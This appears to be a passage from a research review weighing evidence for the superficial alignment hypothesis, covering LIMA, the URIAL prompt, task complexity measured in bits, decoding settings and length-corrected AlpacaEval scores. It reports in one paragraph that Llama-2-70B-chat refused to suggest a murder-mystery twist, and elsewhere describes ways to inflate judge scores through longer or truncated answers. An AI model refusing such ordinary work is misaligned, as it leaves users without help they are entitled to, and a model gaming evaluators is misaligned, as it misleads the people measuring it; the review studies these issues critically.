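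Chen and colleagues also trained a second version of the correction that took only the base model's highest token scores as input, then moved it unchanged from the 7B model to the 13B one. There, the share of answers rated most harmful fell from 80% to zero, and the GSM8K score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. A correction that works on a different model is unlikely to consist of facts or skills specific to the first model.

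### From few parameters to few bits

The output layer is shallow but large, with about 131 million parameters in Llama-2-7B. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) let changes reach every layer but trained only a handful of numbers, which fixed random matrices spread across the model. After reinforcement learning with 13 of these numbers (26 bytes in total), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K.

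Twenty-six bytes hold about 26 letters of plain text, so the training can't have added many facts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. But longer answers with more written-out reasoning go beyond style in the narrow sense.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's text gives the model's starting score as 76%, but its results table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for a smaller one. If 88.2% is correct, the gain is only about three points. Six mathematics tests, most of them harder, provide better evidence. The average score on them rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable parameters, and to 55.2% when every parameter was trainable.

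The starting model was already post-trained. The experiment therefore shows that a further round of training can be tiny, but it provides little evidence about how much a base model must change to become an assistant. Morris and colleagues also note that their results cover only mathematics, and that Qwen may have met similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to do equally well.

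### The shortest program that reaches a score

To measure task complexity, Vergara-Browne and colleagues express examples, parameters and prompts alike in bits. They first define a task *T* as having four parts:

- a set of possible inputs, such as maths problems in words
- a set of possible outputs, such as written answers
- a probability distribution over the inputs, which determines how often each kind of problem comes up
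- a scoring function *S*, which takes an input and an output and returns a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

A program's score on the task is the average of *S* over inputs drawn from that distribution. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(*T* at δ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }

The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting their length:

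C(*T* at δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* with θ) ≥ δ }

The first quantity is presumably huge for grade-school maths at 90%, because the program would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. The second may be small if the model can already do most of this. The difference is how much information the model contains about the task at that level.

A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most *b* bits brings the model to a score of δ. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without the model, but the model is adaptable to them with a small *b* and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how small *b* or how high δ should be, so they plot the whole trade-off between program length and score.

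No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, so the team built many working programs, each of which sets an upper limit on the minimum. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and the code to train on them, and some contain the parameters of an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to the model. A program's length includes the Python script and its data but not standard software libraries. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest.

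The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. For translation from English into French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

These programs hold more text than their size suggests, because the model compresses the prompts and examples, and text it predicts well takes few bits. But the scripts alone take about 2,000 to 8,400 bits, so much of the shortest programs is ordinary code. Programs this small have room to point the model towards a way of working, but hardly enough to teach it arithmetic.

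Reaching a model's best score took far more bits. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) on GSM8K and 25 million (3 megabytes) on IFEval, a test of following instructions. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off on GSM8K at about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). That is roughly the size of the model, so the "program" was in effect a complete new set of weights. The true minimum is probably far lower. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out in another context, a program can store the training data and repeat the training, and the GSM8K data comes to only about 30 million bits.

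After post-training, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the models' scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training bringing out what the models had learned in pretraining. But it also means that post-training put information into the weights that a program megabytes long previously had to supply. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K went from 58.4%, the highest that any program they tried reached with the pretrained model, to 82.8%.

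Two features of the comparison complicate both readings. First, the developers of both models included GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training, which could partly explain why so little further adaptation was needed. The team ran two more tasks to separate out this effect. Second, the team's pretrained models mostly come from the end of the first training stage. If the ones compared here do too, the difference includes the later stages of pretraining, which used another 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3.

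### Is a shallow change the same as a short one?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to using the output layer as a test of superficiality. When they applied the method to Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, it produced neither a short program nor a high score, and other programs were shorter and scored higher. They also see no reason to count only what a linear layer can reach as superficial.

The objection is right that the output layer's failure to learn addition doesn't show that learning addition takes a large change, because a short prompt or a few parameters elsewhere might be enough. But the two methods measure different things. Chen and colleagues test whether a change affects only the last step from hidden state to token, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information is enough to reach a score. A change can therefore take little information to specify and still affect earlier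 steps, or affect only the last step and take a lot of information to specify.

Task complexity also has limits. The program lengths are upper limits, so a long program may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also can't estimate how complex a task is without any model, so the hypothesis depends on a plausible but unmeasured claim that their tasks are complex. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. The 13 parameters in the experiment by Morris and colleagues fit into 26 bytes, but finding them took three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 attempts. A developer who wants to know whether extensive post-training is avoidable needs to know how much work it took to find the program as well as how long the program is.

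### The score is part of the task

The scoring function *S* is part of the task's definition, so changing *S* changes the task even if the questions stay the same. Suppose two testers use the same 800 open-ended questions. One uses an LLM judge's rating as the score, and the other gives a point only if every claim in an answer is correct. If the judge has a length bias and a style bias, a program might earn a high rating by adding the instruction "Write long answers with numbered points." That instruction is 40 characters, or at most 320 bits, and it would do little for correctness.

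Both testers could report their results accurately, and the first would find a much lower complexity, but they would have found a short program for scoring well with that judge. The result for Lin and colleagues' prompt has the same limitation. It shows that about a thousand tokens can make a base model score well with GPT-4, which is evidence of good answers only to the extent that GPT-4's scores track quality.

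This objection doesn't apply to the GSM8K result, where the score depends on the final answer rather than a judge's taste. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately avoided human raters and LLM judges for instruction following too. They used IFEval, which adds rules to its questions, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas, and checks with a program whether the answer follows them.

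Even an automatic check can reward form alone. An answer written entirely in lowercase passes IFEval's lowercase rule no matter how many errors it contains. A short program's high score on IFEval is therefore evidence that a base model can easily learn to follow explicit formatting rules, which few critics of the hypothesis would deny.

None of these scores measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or admits ignorance, so "adapted", the word Vergara-Browne and colleagues prefer to "aligned", suits their findings. Testing dispositions like these with their method would require a different scoring function and situations that ordinary test questions rarely include.

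## Choosing the models and the test conditions

Before a judge reads any answers, the tester chooses two models, a set of prompts, the number of turns in each conversation and a rule for picking tokens. These choices can narrow or widen the gap between the two models' scores. They matter a great deal for the two experiments that did most to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which Zhou and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples and Lin and colleagues wrote an in-context prompt.

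### LIMA's opponents

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote another 200 themselves, and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The resulting model, also called LIMA, answered 300 test prompts, 230 written by other members of the team and 70 taken from Reddit.

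Crowd workers saw a prompt with two answers, one from LIMA and one from another model. They picked the better answer or said that neither was significantly better. GPT-4 later did the same job with the same instructions. These are the crowd workers' verdicts on four of the five opponents:

| Opponent | LIMA equal or better | Opponent strictly better |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |
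| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |

The often-quoted 43% for LIMA against GPT-4 includes ties, so the crowd workers strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. With ties counted as half, LIMA's win rate would be between 21.5% (if all 43% were ties) and 43% (if none were). The LessWrong estimate of 29% with ties excluded would correspond to about 33% with ties counted as half. When GPT-4 was the judge, it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. LIMA did remarkably well for a model trained on so few examples, but it clearly lost to GPT-4.

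A bigger problem is that none of the opponents was a fully post-trained version of LLaMA 65B. The four in the table each had their own pretraining, so the comparisons don't isolate what post-training adds. LIMA may have lost to GPT-4 because its base model was weaker, and beaten DaVinci003 because its base model was stronger.

The fifth opponent, Alpaca 65B, did share LIMA's base model. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 52,000 examples from an existing, automatically generated dataset, and LIMA beat it. This is good evidence that a small, carefully made dataset can be better than a large, carelessly made one. But Alpaca had only supervised fine-tuning, so LIMA's win doesn't show that 1,000 good examples can replace a developer's whole post-training process.

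The team also measured how well the judges agreed, using 50 comparisons. Two judges scored a full point if they gave the same verdict, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and nothing if they picked different winners. Crowd workers scored 82% with one another and 81% with the researchers, who scored 78% among themselves. GPT-4 scored 78% with the crowd workers and 79% with the researchers, so it appeared to agree with people about as well as they agreed with one another. With only 50 comparisons, though, each figure could be off by about ten points. The scoring was also lenient, since a judge who called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%.

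Zhou and colleagues knew that commercial chatbots set a high bar, so they also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's. They rated 25 excellent, found that 19 met the prompt's requirements, and failed 6. Results were similar on 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, with 45% excellent, 35% adequate and 20% failed. This check avoids having to choose a model to compare against, but the researchers were grading their own model. They graded no other model in the same way, so the check can't show how many of the same prompts a fully post-trained LLaMA 65B would have failed. They also concede that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak answer, which a test with one answer per prompt would mostly miss.

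### More data, same grade

*LIMA*'s evidence that extra examples add little comes from a different experiment with a much smaller model. Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on increasingly large sets of Stack Exchange answers. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The grades stayed flat as the training set grew 16-fold.

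A flat line like this can mean that the models stopped improving or that the judge failed to detect further improvement. GPT-3.5 was a fairly weak judge, and it could easily overlook an error in reasoning when giving a single grade for helpfulness. When Raghavendra's team counted errors against known answers, reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands. The extra data in the *LIMA* experiment also came from one website, so we can infer little from the result about adding different kinds of examples, which Zhou and colleagues thought would help.

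GPT-3.5's scores did differ between some models. Models trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher than models trained on unfiltered ones. But the filter removed answers that had few votes, were shorter than 1,200 characters, or were written in the first person. Some of that half point may therefore reflect the answers' length and tone rather than their quality.

### A prompt against a chat model

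Lin and colleagues chose a better comparison, testing each prompted base model against a post-trained version of the same model. Their prompt, URIAL, contains three sample questions. One is the request about torturing a friend, and the other two are about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights and what the common types of renewable energy are. The answers to those two are numbered lists in the chatbot style that the prompt is meant to teach, and they end with an offer of more help.

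The test had 1,000 prompts, most of them from existing sets, including *LIMA*'s. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table shows the average of the six ratings, each from 1 to 5, with the average length of an answer:

| Base model | Prompted: score | Prompted: words | Post-trained: score | Post-trained: words |
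|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 200 | 4.47 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 186 | 4.44 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 171 | 4.67 | 258 |

Two versions of GPT-4 scored 4.79 and 4.80.

The opponents also had weaknesses. Mistral-7B-Instruct had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference optimisation. The chat version of Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, saying that such stories might upset people, and GPT-4 gave it 1 out of 5 for helpfulness. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the system messages they used, which the models' developers recommended, may make a model too cautious. Such refusals are a fault in the opponent, but they don't show that the rest of its training was superficial.

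The URIAL prompt also covers all six of the rated qualities, because it asks for answers that are helpful, safe, truthful, well-structured, detailed and engaging. Meta's recommended system message for Llama-2-chat asks for helpful, safe and honest answers, but not for structure, detail or an engaging tone. A fairer test would ask both models for the same qualities.

Some evidence suggests that this wouldn't have changed much. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) gave a version of the URIAL prompt to a later post-trained model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. On a different test, scored out of 10, the model got 7.92 with no prompt, 7.80 with the instructions alone, and 7.58 with both the instructions and the samples. That test didn't rate engagement or depth separately, so the question is still open for the scores in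 the table.

Lin and colleagues also had people check the judge. Annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations, and human comparisons between pairs of answers agreed with the GPT ratings 87.8% of the time. Approving explanations is the weaker test because the annotators have already read the judge's reasons. On 100 prompts, people preferred the prompted Mistral model 20.0% of the time and the post-trained one 8.9%, with ties in 71.1%. For Llama-2-70B the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. People therefore leaned the same way as GPT-4, but they had a preference on only about a quarter of the prompts.

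### Crowding near the top of the scale

The prompted Llama-2-70B scored only 0.06 less than the better version of GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, but the scale left little room for a larger difference. A judge that gives any sound answer a 5 can't give an excellent one more, so the averages end up close when both models handle most prompts well. For example, if one prompt in ten is hard and the weaker model scores two points lower only on those, the averages differ by just 0.2.

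On factuality, GPT-4 scored 4.90 out of 5 and the prompted Llama-2-70B scored 4.65, so the prompted model lost three and a half times as many points (0.35 against 0.10). The overall average obscures this difference because the prompted model scored higher on engagement, 4.85 to 4.61. Without engagement, the prompted model trails GPT-4 by 0.13, roughly twice as much as before. Its lead over Llama-2-70B-chat stays at about 0.07, so the engagement score doesn't explain that lead.

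The scale could register large differences, since Llama-2-70B scored 3.33 with a bare question-and-answer template in place of URIAL. Crowding mainly makes it hard to tell good models apart, which a test of the hypothesis has to do. A tester can check for crowding by including a model known to be much stronger than the two being compared. If that model barely scores higher, a near-tie between the other two is weak evidence that they are equally good.

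### Does length explain the result?

Length bias can't explain the prompted Llama-2-70B's win over the chat model. LLM judges often favour longer answers, but the prompted model's answers averaged 171 words and the chat model's 258, so a preference for length would have helped the chat model. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored 4.75 with answers averaging 154 words, the shortest average among the chat models in the comparison.

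In the Mistral pair, the prompted answers were longer, at 186 words against 155, so length could have helped there. But when Lin and colleagues tried a version of URIAL with eight samples, the prompted model's answers fell to 161 words and its score only dropped from 4.63 to 4.62. Six extra words are unlikely to account for a lead of 0.18. I think length bias explains neither of URIAL's wins, and that the choice of opponents and the scale deserve more scrutiny.

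### The same prompt against stronger opponents

Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each come with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. Seven of their nine pairs are below:

| Base model | First turn: prompted | First turn: post-trained | Second turn: prompted | Second turn: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
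| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted model won on the first turn in only two of the nine pairs, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two it won in the original study. It lost in all nine on the second turn.

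Much of the change came from improvements in the post-trained models. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the prompted model's first-turn score rose by 0.10 and the post-trained model's by 1.59. Between the two versions of Mistral-7B, the post-trained model gained 0.75 while the prompted one lost 0.50. The original near-ties therefore seem to depend heavily on the post-trained models available in 2023.

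The prompt may also have suited the older base models better. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody had used the newer ones when choosing URIAL's samples. To find better samples for Llama-3.1-8B, they tried 100 candidates and kept the one that raised the MT-Bench score most, then repeated the search twice among the more promising candidates. With three added samples, the first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the post-trained model. This overstates the improvement, because they chose the samples using MT-Bench questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the same samples raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo only from 7.3% to 8.2%. Still, a prompt that worked well in 2023 may not get the best results from a newer base model, so a large gap to the post-trained model can be as misleading as a near-tie.

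With URIAL, GPT-4's base model averaged 5.93 on humanities questions over both turns, while the far smaller Llama-2-7B averaged 8.08. GPT-4's base model can't plausibly know less history and literature than Llama-2-7B, so something about the prompt or the conversation must have kept it from using what it knew. The gap between it and the finished GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence that post-training added knowledge.

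MT-Bench also uses GPT-4 as its judge, the same model that rated most of URIAL's answers in the original study. When URIAL was compared with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4's first-turn scores differed by more than a point, so the original near-ties can't be explained by an inability to detect what post-training adds. The difference may still be superficial, because a judge biased toward a certain style could also widen the gap by giving higher scores to the model with that style.

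### The second question

URIAL's samples each contain one question and one answer, so they are a poor guide to a longer conversation. When Zhao and colleagues extended the samples with a follow-up question and a second answer, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original samples and adding three two-turn ones under a separate heading gave a score of 6.71, closing a little over half of the gap to the post-trained model's 7.73. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, the same addition closed a little under half of the gap.

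LIMA had the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with it, and in six it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. They then added 30 dialogues to the training data and retrained the model from the start. Failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent answers rose from 45% to 76%.

The LIMA paper took this as support for the hypothesis, and I think it is some of the paper's best evidence. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach conversation to a model that has no idea how to hold one, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining. But the result also shows that single-turn tests can miss faults that are common in conversation. LIMA's answers to the 300 test prompts gave no sign of a fault that affected a third of its conversational turns.

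Newer models can have the same fault even after far more training. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, took questions from AlpacaEval and put related questions and answers before them, so that each question appeared both alone and at the end of a conversation. They tested Olmo 3 7B after its supervised fine-tuning, with and without 10,000 extra multi-turn conversations:

| Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate, question alone | Win rate, end of a conversation |
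|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.9% | 10.0% |
| With 10,000 multi-turn conversations | 25.1% | 24.1% |

These two models were nearly equal on single questions but 14 points apart in conversation. The extra training also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 66.7% to 61.4%, which the single-question win rate did not reflect either.

Graf and colleagues compared post-trained models with one another, not with a prompted base model, so they didn't test the hypothesis directly. Their result still suggests that a tester should include conversations of several turns, and give the lightly tuned model some multi-turn examples before concluding that it can't handle them.

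### How the program picks tokens

At temperature 0, the program that runs a model always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, which helps keep the model from repeating the same text over and over.

Lin and colleagues used temperature 0 for every model and added a repetition penalty for the base models only. This is defensible because base models are more prone to repetition loops than chat models. But the settings account for some of the performance that Lin and colleagues attribute to the prompt. Using the same decoding settings on MT-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no in-context examples, against 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. At higher temperatures,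 the base model without examples did much worse, while the post-trained model scored about the same regardless of the settings.

Among other things, post-training makes a model reliable when its tokens are sampled at random. A test at temperature 0 can't show this benefit, which matters to anyone who wants varied answers. But a test at temperature 1 could make a base model's unlucky tokens look like a lack of knowledge. It is sensible to run both models at several settings and report each model's best result as well as its result at the settings users will have.

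The difference between 6.61 and 7.00 is small on a ten-point scale, but how much the samples seem to help also depends on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model wins a direct comparison with a strong opponent. Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of the time without samples, about 8% with URIAL, and 12.5% with three random samples from a high-quality dataset.

What the samples teach is mostly what a good answer looks like. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the URIAL prompt, or mixed them up, and measured the first-turn score again:

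| Samples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with one another's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with the right answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

A prompt with three answers and no questions did almost as well as the full prompt. Three answers can't have taught the model much about the test's subjects, so the result fits the view that in-context alignment works by showing the model a format. But the result concerns only what the prompt adds, and doesn't explain the remaining gap of more than a point between these prompted models and their post-trained versions.

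The decoding method can also bias a comparison that doesn't use a judge. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each mathematics problem. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama-3-70B solved more grade-school problems than the post-trained version, by 33 percentage points. With eight worked examples, the lead shrank to four points. But the base models began each attempt with a different likely first token, while the post-trained models sampled at random, so the results don't show how much of the lead was due to the decoding method.

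### Tests on newer base models

Later work on in-context alignment often kept the 2023 models. *RIDE* (2025) reports that a base model with better samples can outperform its post-trained counterpart, but it used Mistral-7B-v0.1 and its first Instruct version, a pair that was one of the two exceptions in the retest. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) used the same Mistral pair and two sizes of Llama 2. Repeating a test on the pairs that first gave the result doesn't show that the result holds for other pairs.

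Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a different method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. When the base model is unsure of its next token, a second model scores the most likely candidates and shifts the choice towards those it rates highly. With 20 to 40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models matched or beat the post-trained versions on most of their benchmarks. Llama 3 base models caught up on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. Testing only one of these families would have led to a different conclusion about post-training.

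The Qwen3 result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. The second model was as large as the one it steered and had itself been trained on thousands of rated answers, so the combination was not really a lightly tuned model. A reward model provided those ratings, and another from the same series scored the final answers, so the steering may have been fitted to the judge's particular biases. But when Hu and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-4o as the judge, they found the same ranking of steering methods.

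"Base" may also mean something different in each of the two families. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B already uses its chat template correctly as a base model, whereas Llama-3.1-8B did not consistently follow the template until the researchers also trained its output layer. Qwen3-8B presumably saw many conversations in that format during pretraining. Base models can still be sensitive to the template, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that changing it significantly altered the scores of Qwen2.5-32B.

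If a developer has moved part of an assistant's training into pretraining, a near-tie between the base and post-trained models shows that the last stage added little, but not that ordinary text was enough to teach the rest. Olmo 3 is fully documented, so a tester can avoid this problem by prompting a checkpoint saved before the instruction data was added.

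## Correcting for answer length

An LLM judge may prefer an answer just because it is longer. This length bias is among the best-known faults of LLM judges, and Dubois and colleagues built a standard numerical correction for it for the benchmark AlpacaEval. Many results about lightly tuned models are AlpacaEval scores, but only some of them have been corrected for length.

### How AlpacaEval produces a win rate

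AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a web demo of Alpaca, an early open assistant. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) traces them to five older test sets, the largest of which supplied 252. Version 2.0 uses the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as both the fixed baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

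AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the two answers so that the judge couldn't favour whichever came first. At first they didn't correct for length, because the human raters in their data had a similar bias. According to the benchmark's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, when one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, people preferred the longer one 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human raters on 62.2% of comparisons, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater.

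The same rule ranked models poorly, though. Its ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking from human preferences, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. Nine models is a small sample, but the human raters evidently rewarded much besides length.

Length became a bigger problem once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, because a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers longer than people would want. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the instruction asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of well over 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

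### How far a prompt can move the score

Dubois and colleagues measured the problem by giving the same model different instructions about length. In one condition they asked for as much detail as possible. In another they asked the model to be as concise as it could while still including everything necessary. These are some of the win rates, before and after their correction:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
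|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

One sentence in the prompt shifted GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by up to 41 points. It also moved Claude 2.1 from level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to almost nine points ahead. A gap that large between a lightly tuned model and a fully post-trained one would normally look like a substantial finding.

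The correction reduced the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and verbose answers to about 10 points and nearly eliminated Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's verbose answers still scored 12 points higher than its concise ones. Some of that difference may be bias that the correction missed, and some may be real improvement, since more detail can make an answer better.

### The regression behind the corrected rate

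The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the tested model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, in which three terms add up to determine the chance of a win:

P(win) = logistic(*M* + *L* + *I*), where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

- *M*, the model term, is θ(tested model) − θ(baseline). It represents how much better or worse the tested model is in general, and a negative value favours the baseline.
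- *L*, the length term, is φ × tanh(*d* / *s*). Here *d* is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ is how strongly length affected the verdicts on this particular model.
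- *I*, the instruction term, is (ψ(tested model) − ψ(baseline)) × γ, where γ is the difficulty of the instruction. It allows for a baseline that is, for example, unusually strong at coding.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models then on the leaderboard, and fitted the other numbers separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. To get the corrected win rate, they set *L* to zero for every instruction, compute logistic(*M* + *I*), and average the results. The corrected rate is a prediction from the fitted curve, made without running the judge again.

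A developer could exploit this correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' length and predict many wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the correction raised a raw win rate of 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% and barely changed the results for ordinary models.

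They also compared the regression with simpler methods. One takes the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and the win rate where it wrote less, and averages the two. This average is unreliable when a model nearly always writes more, because one of the two groups is then almost empty. It was also far easier to cheat than the regression by truncating answers.

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose a model term of −0.5, a length coefficient of 0.8 and an instruction term of zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The sum is 0.11, and logistic(0.11) gives a raw win rate of about 53%. Without the length term the sum is −0.5, and the corrected rate is about 38%. The same model would get other raw rates at other lengths:

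| Length compared with the baseline | Length term | Sum | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.61 | −1.11 | 25% | 38% |
| Equal | 0 | −0.50 | 38% | 38% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.61 | 0.11 | 53% | 38% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 0.77 | 0.27 | 57% | 38% |

If its answers were the same length as the baseline's, the model would lose almost two in three comparisons, even though its uncorrected win rate of 53% makes it look slightly better than the baseline.

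### Who rose and who fell

When Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the March 2024 leaderboard, proprietary models mostly rose, because they tended to write shorter answers. The biggest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF or similar methods.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
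| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Mistral tuned by Snorkel | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Mistral tuned by Contextual AI | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Much of the ground that Snorkel's tuned Mistral model seemed to have gained on the leading companies' models came from the length of its answers. Before the correction, it scored higher than Claude 3 Opus and 19 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. After the correction, it was ten points behind Claude and level with GPT-4. Someone who saw only the raw leaderboard could easily have concluded that a small team with an open base model and some preference data had caught up with the leading companies, and that the rest of those companies' post-training was worth little.

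Changes in rank exaggerate some of these movements. Guanaco-13B fell 12 places when its score changed by only half a percentage point, because the scores at the bottom of the table were close together.

Dubois and colleagues say the pattern fits the idea that open models had exploited the judge's length bias. Developers needn't have been targeting AlpacaEval for this to happen, because training on preference data that favors longer answers will make a model wordier. Hu and colleagues examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten reward models score GPT-4's answers, and on average detailed answers scored highest and concise ones lowest, with ordinary answers in between.

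These tuned open models were trained on far more than a thousand examples, so most weren't lightly tuned in the sense used here. For a lightly tuned model, correcting for length can raise or lower its score. Alpaca-7B wrote short answers, and the correction raised its score from 2.6% to 5.9%. The prompted Llama-2-70B in the URIAL experiment also wrote shorter answers than its opponent, so length bias would have counted against it. A critic has to check which model wrote more before attributing a near-tie to length bias.

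### Training on the longest answers

If LLM judges favour long answers, training on long answers should be an easy way to raise a model's scores. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, selecting those with the longest responses regardless of quality. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on *LIMA*'s hand-picked examples in 46.3% of comparisons, and preferred the *LIMA* model's in 28.3%. GPT-3.5 had rated most of the 1,000 long examples 3.5 out of 5, well below those that a rival method selected for their high ratings.

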